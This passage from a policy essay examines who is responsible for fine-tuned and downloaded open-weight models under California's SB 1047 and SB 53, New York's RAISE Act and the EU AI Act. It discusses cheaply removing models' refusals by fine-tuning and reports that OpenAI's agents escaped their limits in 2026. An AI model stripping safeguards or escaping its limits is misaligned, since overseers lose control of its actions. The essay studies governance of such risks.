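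For the largest models, hardware is still an obstacle. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H200, a processor common in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights therefore takes at least twelve H200s, which leaves 132 gigabytes for everything else, including the working memory that each conversation requires. Such processors usually come in servers of eight, so in practice a user would need two servers with sixteen processors. Even at the $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues gave for the smaller H100, sixteen would cost $400,000.

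Fine-tuning K3 can take much more memory than running it. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B needs about eight bytes of memory per weight. At that rate, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need around 22 terabytes, or roughly 160 of these processors, though methods such as LoRA need far less. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

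Renting lowers the barrier considerably. At $3 an hour per processor, an assumed but plausible price, a user could run K3 on sixteen processors for about $1,150 a day. Identity checks on computing customers would matter most here, because a person who can't afford the hardware has to rent it from a company that could at least know who they are.

Smaller models and compressed versions avoid the problem. The table gives the memory that the weights alone require.

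| Model | Size of the weights | 141-gigabyte processors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as Moonshot published it | 1,560 GB | 12 |
| Kimi K3 if somebody compressed it to 2 bits per weight | 700 GB | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B at 1 byte per weight | 405 GB | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI published it | About 65 GB | 1 |
| The distilled R1 with 8 billion weights, at 1 byte each | 8 GB | 1, or a good personal computer |

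Compression can't shrink K3 as much as it can many models, because Moonshot already stores it at about four and a half bits per weight. Compressing it to two bits per weight would let it fit on a single server but would probably make its answers worse. Users who can accept slow answers can also keep part of a model in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper.

Distillation shrinks a model far more, but the model also loses more ability. The small version of R1 has 350 times fewer weights than K3 and can't match it on hard problems, but it runs on a computer that millions of people own. Its users don't need a host or a rented processor, so even a strict rule requiring computing providers to check their customers' identities wouldn't cover them.

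## California's SB 1047 and the fight over responsibility for fine-tuned derivatives

Nobody supervises a private copy of a downloaded model, but its developer can act before releasing it. In 2024 California's legislature tried to require developers of the largest models to act at that stage. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February. Both houses had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Before passing the bill, the legislature changed several times how far developers would be responsible for models that other people made from theirs, and the final version still left gaps.

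### Which models the bill covered

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model could qualify in two ways:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), at a cost of over $100 million at average cloud prices.
- Someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million.

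These thresholds were high for 2024. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power required by the first test. Meta said that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which was also well below that threshold. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

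The bill also defined a "covered model derivative", which could be any of four things:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had changed after training in ways unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million
- a copy that someone had combined with other software

The third item looks like a drafting mistake. At the ratio in the bill's own thresholds, $100 million per 10²⁶ operations, fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost $30 million. A $40 million fine-tune would then create a new covered model and a $20 million one would create a derivative, but a $5,000 one would create neither. Nearly all real fine-tuning is that cheap, and the drafters probably meant to count the resulting models as derivatives. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text,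 describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

### What the developer had to do

Most of the duties fell on the developer, meaning whoever first trained a covered model or created a new one by fine-tuning above both thresholds. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, removing safeguards and adding tools.

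Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. The developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against such harms from both the model and its derivatives. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

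Reasonable care is an old standard from negligence law. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explains it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with similar companies' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that had attacked its own model before release, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, would have had a much better defence than one that had only counted how often its model refused harmful requests.

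The bill limited the developer's responsibility by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. According to the section-by-section guide, judges would probably have asked whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's model.

The bill would have voided licence terms that passed a developer's liability to the people who downloaded its model. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that harm caused by a derivative could be traced to that derivative. This would have given them a legal reason to work on the fingerprints and marks that investigators use to trace a model's origin.

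The Attorney General could have sued for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

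### Where the shutdown duty stopped

The bill's shutdown requirement was narrower than its duty of care. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". OpenAI would have needed the ability to stop a covered model in ChatGPT, but not a copy that somebody had downloaded. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, but for derivatives this duty covered only those they controlled.

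In STAMP's terms, the bill required a control action only where the developer could still perform it. For copies outside its control, the developer had to take precautions before release. This division was sensible, but a developer could comply fully with the shutdown duty and still be unable to stop the most dangerous version of its model.

The bill also imposed duties on companies that operated large computing clusters, which it defined by their network speed and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that capacity takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, depending on numerical precision. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

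When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to do the following:

- collect the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- record the internet addresses that the customer used and the times of access
- keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
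- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer used to train or run models

The last duty could have let someone other than the developer stop a downloaded model, but only if a very large customer was running it. Renting sixteen processors to run a model would not have triggered any of these checks, which were aimed at training.

### How the legislature moved the line

The early drafts required much more of the original developer. Under the text before the Legislature on 8 April 2024, every modified copy remained a derivative, however much training someone else had added. The developer had to implement reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using the model to make a derivative that caused a critical harm. Read literally, the text also required the developer to be able to shut down every copy on any person's computer, which is impossible once the weights are public.

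Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that Wiener offered to protect open-source developers from liability for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, and to limit the shutdown requirement. The table shows how the bill's text changed.

| Version | When a fine-tuned model stopped being the original developer's derivative | What the developer had to be able to shut down | Objection that the change answered |
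|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Never, unless it was an entirely independently trained model | All copies and derivatives in any person's custody, control or possession | |
| 5 June | When fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power of the original training | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, except those released under standard public licences | Developers can't answer for models that others have largely remade, or switch off downloads |
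| Committee amendments, June | When fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations; whoever did it became the developer | The covered model, and derivatives that the developer controlled | The licence exception was hard to interpret |
| Final text, August | When fine-tuning also cost over $10 million | Only covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled | Startups that fine-tuned open models might acquire the duties of a frontier developer |

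The version of the bill that reached the California Legislature on 5 June had introduced a relative test. It set the boundary for a fine-tune at 25% of the computing power used to train the original model, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations if the original took 10²⁶. The EU later chose a relative test for companies that modify models, too. To apply such a test, a company has to know how much computing power went into the original, which developers don't always publish. The committee's fixed number avoided this problem.

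The committee also closed a loophole involving developers' own copies of their models. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties without specifying who had to own them, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The new text made developers responsible for derivatives as well as covered models. The committee also tied the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, and assured open-source users that their downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch".

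The committee was much less confident about the fine-tuning threshold. Under its amendments, the original developer remained responsible until somebody else had added nearly a third as much computing power as the original training used. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples, or up to about 200,000 tokens, were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. By those figures, that is at most about one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million in the original training. The committee responded by letting a regulator adjust the threshold from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

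This exposed a problem that no computing-power threshold could solve. A high threshold protects small companies from duties they can't meet, but it leaves the original developer responsible for almost every change that strangers make. A threshold low enough to cover dangerous fine-tuning would also cover students and hobbyists. Computing power indicates reasonably well who can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

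The August amendments protected small companies. Calvin stresses that a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer, and that no agency could lower this amount. Only a company's own fine-tuning would count toward the threshold, not the training others had done before it.

The same amendments helped original developers by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The older wording required a developer to be able to give reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk. The new wording required it to act sensibly, given what it could have known.

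### Three cases under the final text

Suppose a California company trains a covered model, publishes the weights, and later learns that three different people are using them.

Someone who spends $500 to remove a model's refusals has no duties as a developer under SB 1047, although other laws still apply to any crime they commit. The original developer doesn't have to shut down the altered model, because the developer doesn't control it. But if the altered model helps someone cause a critical harm, the Attorney General can ask whether the original developer took reasonable care before release.

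Because of the drafting mistake, the developer could argue that a $500 fine-tune doesn't fit the definition of a derivative, but the argument probably isn't very good. The developer's duties also applied to the covered model itself, and it had to consider in its tests what fine-tuning could do. If a cheap and foreseeable change made the model dangerous, a court could conclude that publishing the original had materially enabled the harm. Such changes were certainly foreseeable by 2024, because Qi, Zeng and colleagues had published their fine-tuning experiments the year before.

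If another company fine-tunes the model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of $40 million, it has made a new covered model and become its developer. It needs its own safety protocol, tests, audits and shutdown capability, and is responsible for what it releases. The committee described responsibility as shifting to the company at this point.

The original developer would still have had some responsibility. Its protocol would have had to address the risk that someone would use its model to create another covered model that caused critical harm. Its position would have been strong if the second company had added the dangerous skill, and weaker if the original model already had it.

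The rule was less clear if two companies fine-tuned the same model in turn, each using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 4 × 10²⁵. Neither company would have done enough to become a developer, but the resulting model might have had too much fine-tuning to count as a derivative of the original company's model. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from arranging this deliberately, but it is not clear that those principles would have helped if the second company had found the first one's model on a hub.

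**A company abroad runs an unmodified copy.** The definition of a derivative includes every unmodified copy, whatever it cost, so the original developer must have taken reasonable care to prevent this one from causing critical harm. The developer has no duty to shut the copy down, as the section-by-section guide confirms for all copies that other people run. The foreign company isn't a developer, because it trained nothing, and would have duties only if it operated a large enough cluster. Even then, California would have found it hard to enforce those duties against a company with no business in the United States.

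If a developer's unpublished weights had been stolen, the developer couldn't have shut down the thief's copy. But SB 1047 would have required it to report the theft within 72 hours, and a court could have examined whether its security was adequate.

In all three cases, the original developer has some responsibility for what it did before release but does not have to control the copy afterwards. Only the second case adds another responsible developer.

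### The case against making developers answer for strangers

Opponents objected that the bill held developers responsible for other people's choices. In a May 2024 letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), an industry coalition complained that the bill focused on the developer and ignored everyone else involved in turning a model into a product. The coalition warned that developers might be liable for uses "over which they have no control".

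Meta had the most obvious reason to worry, as the largest American company that published its best models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, who objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He also complained that the bill required companies to meet standards that didn't exist. This was a fair criticism, because developers need to know in advance which tests a court will accept as reasonable, and in 2024 there was little agreement on how to test what strangers could make from a model.

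Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argued that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in August that no developer could predict every possible use of its model, and that the bill would punish developers for failing to do so. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted legislators to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

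Ng's comparison works well for most uses of a general model but less well for the harms in SB 1047, because a motor adds nothing to the explosive in a bomb, while a model might supply knowledge that an attacker lacks. The bill's test, which was meant to separate these cases, was whether the model had materially enabled the harm.

Some critics were more concerned about who would lose access to advanced models. In a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' site, Representative Zoe Lofgren pointed out that small companies depend on advanced models that larger ones give away. She expected the larger companies to stop releasing them if they became liable for misuse. Her letter also objected to kill switches, but the June amendments had already largely addressed that objection for downloaded copies.

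Mozilla (2024), writing with the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, proposed that each developer or deployer should have duties in proportion to its ability to cause or reduce harm. This principle is attractive, and it supports giving duties to hosts and companies that use models as well as to developers. It is less helpful when an anonymous person runs a model at home to do harm, because the person most able to prevent the harm intends it.

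### The case for acting before release

Supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the same loss of control. They argued that if nobody can reliably stop a dangerous copy later, the law has to influence the decision to publish. The developer makes that decision and is the party with the money, staff and access to test the model beforehand.

Wiener denied that he wanted to end open releases. He told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator, a company that funds startups, "I support open source," according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. In his statement to the Assembly committee, he presented the bill as guardrails for the largest models and compared AI with earlier technologies that had grown unchecked.

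Two of the most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, supported the bill, together with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their joint letter of 7 August, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), calls it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that companies would not need a licence or a government agency's permission to train a model. The Assembly committee said the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what the leading developers already claimed to do.

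Calvin also argued that the bill added less liability than its critics feared. Ordinary negligence law already requires people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and the August text did not hold a developer responsible if an attacker could have managed just as well without its model. This partly answers Li's objection, because a developer would have had to investigate a few extreme uses rather than predict every use.

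The two sides disagreed most about what a careful developer should do when its tests find a serious danger. Evidence since 2024 shows that safeguards added after training are very easy to remove from open models, so a developer with a truly dangerous model may have no reasonable precaution except to keep the weights private. Opponents were therefore right that the bill could have stopped some open releases. Supporters could reply that it was meant to stop those releases, and that every model available in 2024 was probably too small to be affected.

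In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill only if the legislature amended it, asking among other things for penalties to depend more on actual harm. After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between its own proposal and the original, and that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic offered its models only as closed services, so the rules on derivatives threatened its business much less than Meta's. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters, and Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents.

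### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

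Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to regulate AI, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. Axios reports that he planned to work on those rules with Li and other researchers.

Newsom's veto message doesn't mention fine-tuning, derivatives or open-weight models, so the veto did not settle who should be responsible for them, but his two main objections affect the question. His point about small models is stronger when people can distil or specialise a large one cheaply, since the result may fall far below any threshold based on training cost. His preference for judging systems by how people use them would shift attention from developers to deployers. That works when the deployer is a hospital or a bank, but it offers little protection against private users.

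### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

Wiener returned with SB 53, a narrower bill that relies on disclosure, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and models that reach a high computing threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each model they release. Catastrophic risks are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Smaller companies that reach the computing threshold have lighter reporting duties. The committee notes that the bill sets no standards for these documents, so a developer mainly has to explain what, if anything, it does about the risks.

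SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped much of the rest of SB 1047's controls. It has no category of covered model derivatives, no duty to build a shutdown capability, no identity checks by cluster operators and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer that publishes its weights must disclose its precautions, but the law doesn't make it liable for failing to take reasonable care over what others build with them.

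Fine-tuning still matters in SB 53, mostly when the developer does it. The computing power used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model, but not when someone else modifies the model.

Under SB 53, the stranger with $500 still has no duties, and neither does the foreign company that runs an unmodified copy. The company that spends $40 million on fine-tuning probably has none either, because the law appears to require a developer to have used the full 10²⁶ operations itself. SB 1047 set its threshold for fine-tuning at less than a third of that number and would have made the company responsible for its new model.

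New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047, since it would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had no separate threshold for fine-tuning, but it covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. SB 1047's definition of a derivative did not cover distilled models, because they have their own weights and aren't copies.

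Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. New York thus also replaced a proposed release ban with disclosure requirements. The ban would have made a developer consider, before publishing a model's weights, what others might do with them.

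## How the EU AI Act passes duties from developer to modifier

The European Union's AI Act places duties on some of the people who modify a model, as SB 1047 would have done. The duties apply to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and anyone who changes such a model enough also becomes a provider. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

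The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model before a developer's duties pass to them. The European Commission gave its answer in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", meaning its advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name, even for free. So when a developer uploads its model to a hub, the developer is the provider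 rather than the hub.

| Duty of the provider | Ordinary model | Ordinary model that is free and open-source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
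| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, it tests whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without.

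Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of which is about 1.27 × 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token for this model, so Meta must have used about 15.6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning all the weights takes the same number of operations per token, so a company that does this becomes a provider if it trains the model on more than about 5.2 trillion tokens.

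| What the company does to Llama 3.1 405B | Operations | Share of the original training | Is the company a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes its refusals with 200,000 tokens | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | About one part in 78 million | No |
| Trains it on 100 billion tokens of legal text | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.6% | No |
| Trains it on 2 trillion tokens in several languages | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 13% | No, unless it can't know or estimate Meta's figure |
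| Trains it on 6 trillion tokens in several languages | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 38% | Yes |

The fine-tune that removes the refusals uses about one 26-millionth of the compute at which the EU AI Act passes duties to the modifier. Removing them may take even less, since abliteration needs hardly any training.

In the third row, training on 2 trillion tokens takes well under a third of Meta's total compute but more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. If Meta had kept its figure secret and the company couldn't estimate it, the fallback would have applied and the company would have become a provider. A developer that publishes less about its model can therefore create more duties for the people who modify it.

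In principle, the European Commission could treat someone who removes a model's safeguards as a provider, because the one-third test is only indicative and removing refusals can greatly change a model's risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that it won't, since the FAQ describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional cases and ties them specifically to the one-third test. The guidelines also don't explain what happens when two companies modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original computing power.

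For closed fine-tuning, the European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. OpenAI keeps the weights of its customers' fine-tuned models, so it would probably remain the provider even after a very large training job.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. The company in the last row would have to account for its 6 trillion tokens but not for Meta's 15.6 trillion.

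This limit helps less if the original model has systemic risk, as Llama 3.1 405B presumably does. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it. Those duties would be hard to confine to the modification, because a safety test measures what the whole model can do.

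### The objection that computing power measures effort

Like SB 1047's threshold, the one-third test can impose duties on a company that trains a model further on trillions of tokens of harmless text, but not on somebody who spends a few dollars removing a model's refusals.

The Commission accepts part of this criticism. It calls computing power an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but prefers it because companies can estimate a single number fairly easily, even before training ends. A spokesperson quoted by The Stack called the similar test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward. The Commission also says it may change its approach and is looking for other criteria that small companies could check easily. *Beyond the Binary* similarly describes a model's size as an imperfect but useful measure of risk.

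The guidelines use a relative test so that people who modify small models don't get an unfair advantage or disadvantage. Training on the same text takes fifty times as much computing power for a model with 400 billion weights as for one with 8 billion. A fixed computing threshold would therefore let someone change the small model much more before any duties applied.

The Commission also argues that the original developer can't reasonably predict how the risks will change when someone else adds a third as much training as the model originally had, so the modifier should assess them. It admits that few modifications are this large today and says the test is mainly preparation for the future.

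This is a good reason for giving duties to a company that largely remakes a model. It also implies that the original developer still has to account for cheaper changes, at least when the model has systemic risk. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that, under the Act, the factors that influence systemic risk include how a model is released and whether its safeguards can be removed. The developer therefore has to consider the fifty-cent fine-tune before it publishes the weights, much as it would have had to under SB 1047.

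For a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, there may be nobody with a duty to consider systemic risk. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but somebody has to notice the danger first.

The duties that follow from further training can depend on who does it, as Z.ai's models show. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 have the same base, so the Commission would regard them as stages of one model, and Z.ai's duties would cover both. If another company had downloaded GLM-5.2 and achieved the same gains with less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, it would not have become a provider, even though it had more than doubled the model's score on turning flaws into working attacks.

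The rules for counting computing power leave similar gaps. A company that distils a large model into a small one doesn't have to count the computing power used to train the large one, but the total for a merged model includes the training of all the models merged into it. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would take a few minutes and produce a model above the systemic-risk threshold, though it isn't clear whether the person who merged them would be a provider.

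### Which open models are exempt

To qualify for the exemption in the table above, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model for free. The MIT licence and Apache 2.0 meet these conditions. The European Commission rules out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, as Llama 3.2's does. Kimi K3's licence almost certainly fails too, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

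A developer can take some safety measures and still keep the exemption. It may verify users before they download a model, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate against them, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and objective. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source doesn't allow such restrictions.

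The exemption rests on two ideas, that openness promotes research and that a published model is already transparent. If anyone can examine the weights and read how the model works, separate documents for the authorities add less. Publication reveals little about the training data, so the copyright policy and data summary remain compulsory.

Neither idea justifies exempting a model with systemic risk from safety tests, because people can inspect a dangerous model and still be harmed by it. The Act therefore withdraws the whole exemption for such models, including the part that covers documentation. A developer can't avoid this by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the underlying risk. This seems especially true when users can remove the safeguards.

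### What the Code of Practice asks of open-weight developers

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Code's signatories include OpenAI and Mistral, which have both published open-weight models. Providers that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

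ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) outlines how signatories handle each risk. They test the model, gather other evidence, estimate the risk and monitor the model once it is on the market. They also have to decide whether the risk is acceptable before they release the model. This is the most important step for developers of open-weight models, because they can't reverse a release.

Monitoring is much harder for an open-weight developer, which has to rely on the indirect evidence that Tse and colleagues recommend. Signatories also report to the AI Office on their models' risks and safeguards, so an open-weight developer that discovers a new danger can at least warn it.

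Signatories to the Code commit to protecting a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. The wording in *AI Act Documents*, an online collection of the Act and related texts, also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. This exemption is sensible if a thief would gain nothing that a download doesn't offer. However, each stronger open release relaxes the security commitment for every weaker closed model. Depending on how the developer compares the models, that could include a closed model with a dangerous skill that the open one lacks.

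### When a licence excludes the EU

A developer outside the EU might not avoid these duties just by releasing its model elsewhere. If a European company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission would normally treat the developer as the model's provider, even if the developer never dealt with a European customer.

If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products, the European company instead becomes the provider of a model it didn't train. It may not have changed the model, so the rule that limits a modifier's duties to its modification would help little. It would need documentation and a summary of training data, which perhaps only the foreign developer could supply. If the model has systemic risk, the company would also have to test it and reduce its risks.

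The company couldn't use the open-source exemption, because a licence that forbids use in the EU doesn't let everyone use the model. It would probably also be breaching the licence. Most companies would be wise to use a different model.

It is less clear what a developer has to do to exclude the EU. Uploading a model to a public hub for download in the EU normally counts as placing it on the market there. The guidelines don't settle whether a licence term excluding the EU is enough when people there can still download the file. A developer that also blocked downloads from the EU would have a stronger case, although people could get copies elsewhere.

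### What a recall could reach

Under *Article 93* of the Act, as published on the European Commission's website, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. In product law, a withdrawal usually stops further sales, while a recall tries to retrieve products people already have. The table applies those meanings to AI models.

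| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Refuse customers in the EU or switch off certain features | Block European downloads from the developer's own page or add an approval step |
| Withdraw | Stop offering the model | Take down the developer's files and ask hubs and hosts to stop offering copies |
| Recall | Shut down every copy, with the help of any cloud partners | Ask people to delete their copies, without being able to check that they have |

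The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a recall can work well for a closed model. In STAMP's terms, the Commission is a controller above the developer, but it relies on the developer to carry out its order, so the order can achieve only what the developer can still do.

The Commission can send its request only to providers. These include the original developer, a modifier that crossed the one-third compute threshold, and a European company that became the provider because the licence excluded the EU. A hub that only stores the files isn't a provider, and a host that runs the model unchanged probably isn't either. Someone who modified the model with less compute than the threshold, or who runs a copy at home, isn't a provider.

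National regulators enforce the Act's rules for most AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. They may therefore be able to act against someone who builds a product on a dangerous model, but probably not against someone who has a private copy that isn't part of a product.

A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, could at least persuade a developer to do what it can. But once the developer has removed its files and warned its users, a larger fine wouldn't recover any more copies.

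### Enforcement so far

On 11 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could use its strongest powers to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. OpenAI ran those agents itself, so the threat concerned the kind of model that a developer can withdraw.

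So far the Commission has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes one set of requests about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that a request doesn't establish a breach.

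The questions about monitoring matter most for open-weight developers, because the answers could help the Commission decide what it can reasonably expect from a company that can't see how people use its model. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders don't know whether any of them publish weights.

The date a model reached the EU market also affects what the Commission can demand. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which gives Meta another year for Llama 3.1. OpenAI gets no extra time for gpt-oss-120b, which it published three days after the 2025 cutoff.

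Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes several channels the AI Office has opened for complaints. A company that builds on someone else's model can report the model's provider, and a provider's staff can report their employer anonymously. The general complaints tool covers AI systems but not the duties of model providers, so a member of the public who finds a dangerous derivative on a hub can't use it to report the original developer. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

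The Commission also wants to rely less on companies' own accounts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself. It needs the provider's cooperation to test a closed model, but it could download an open-weight model and its public derivatives like anyone else. It may not have enough staff, however. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

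## Foreign-made open-weight models hosted in another country

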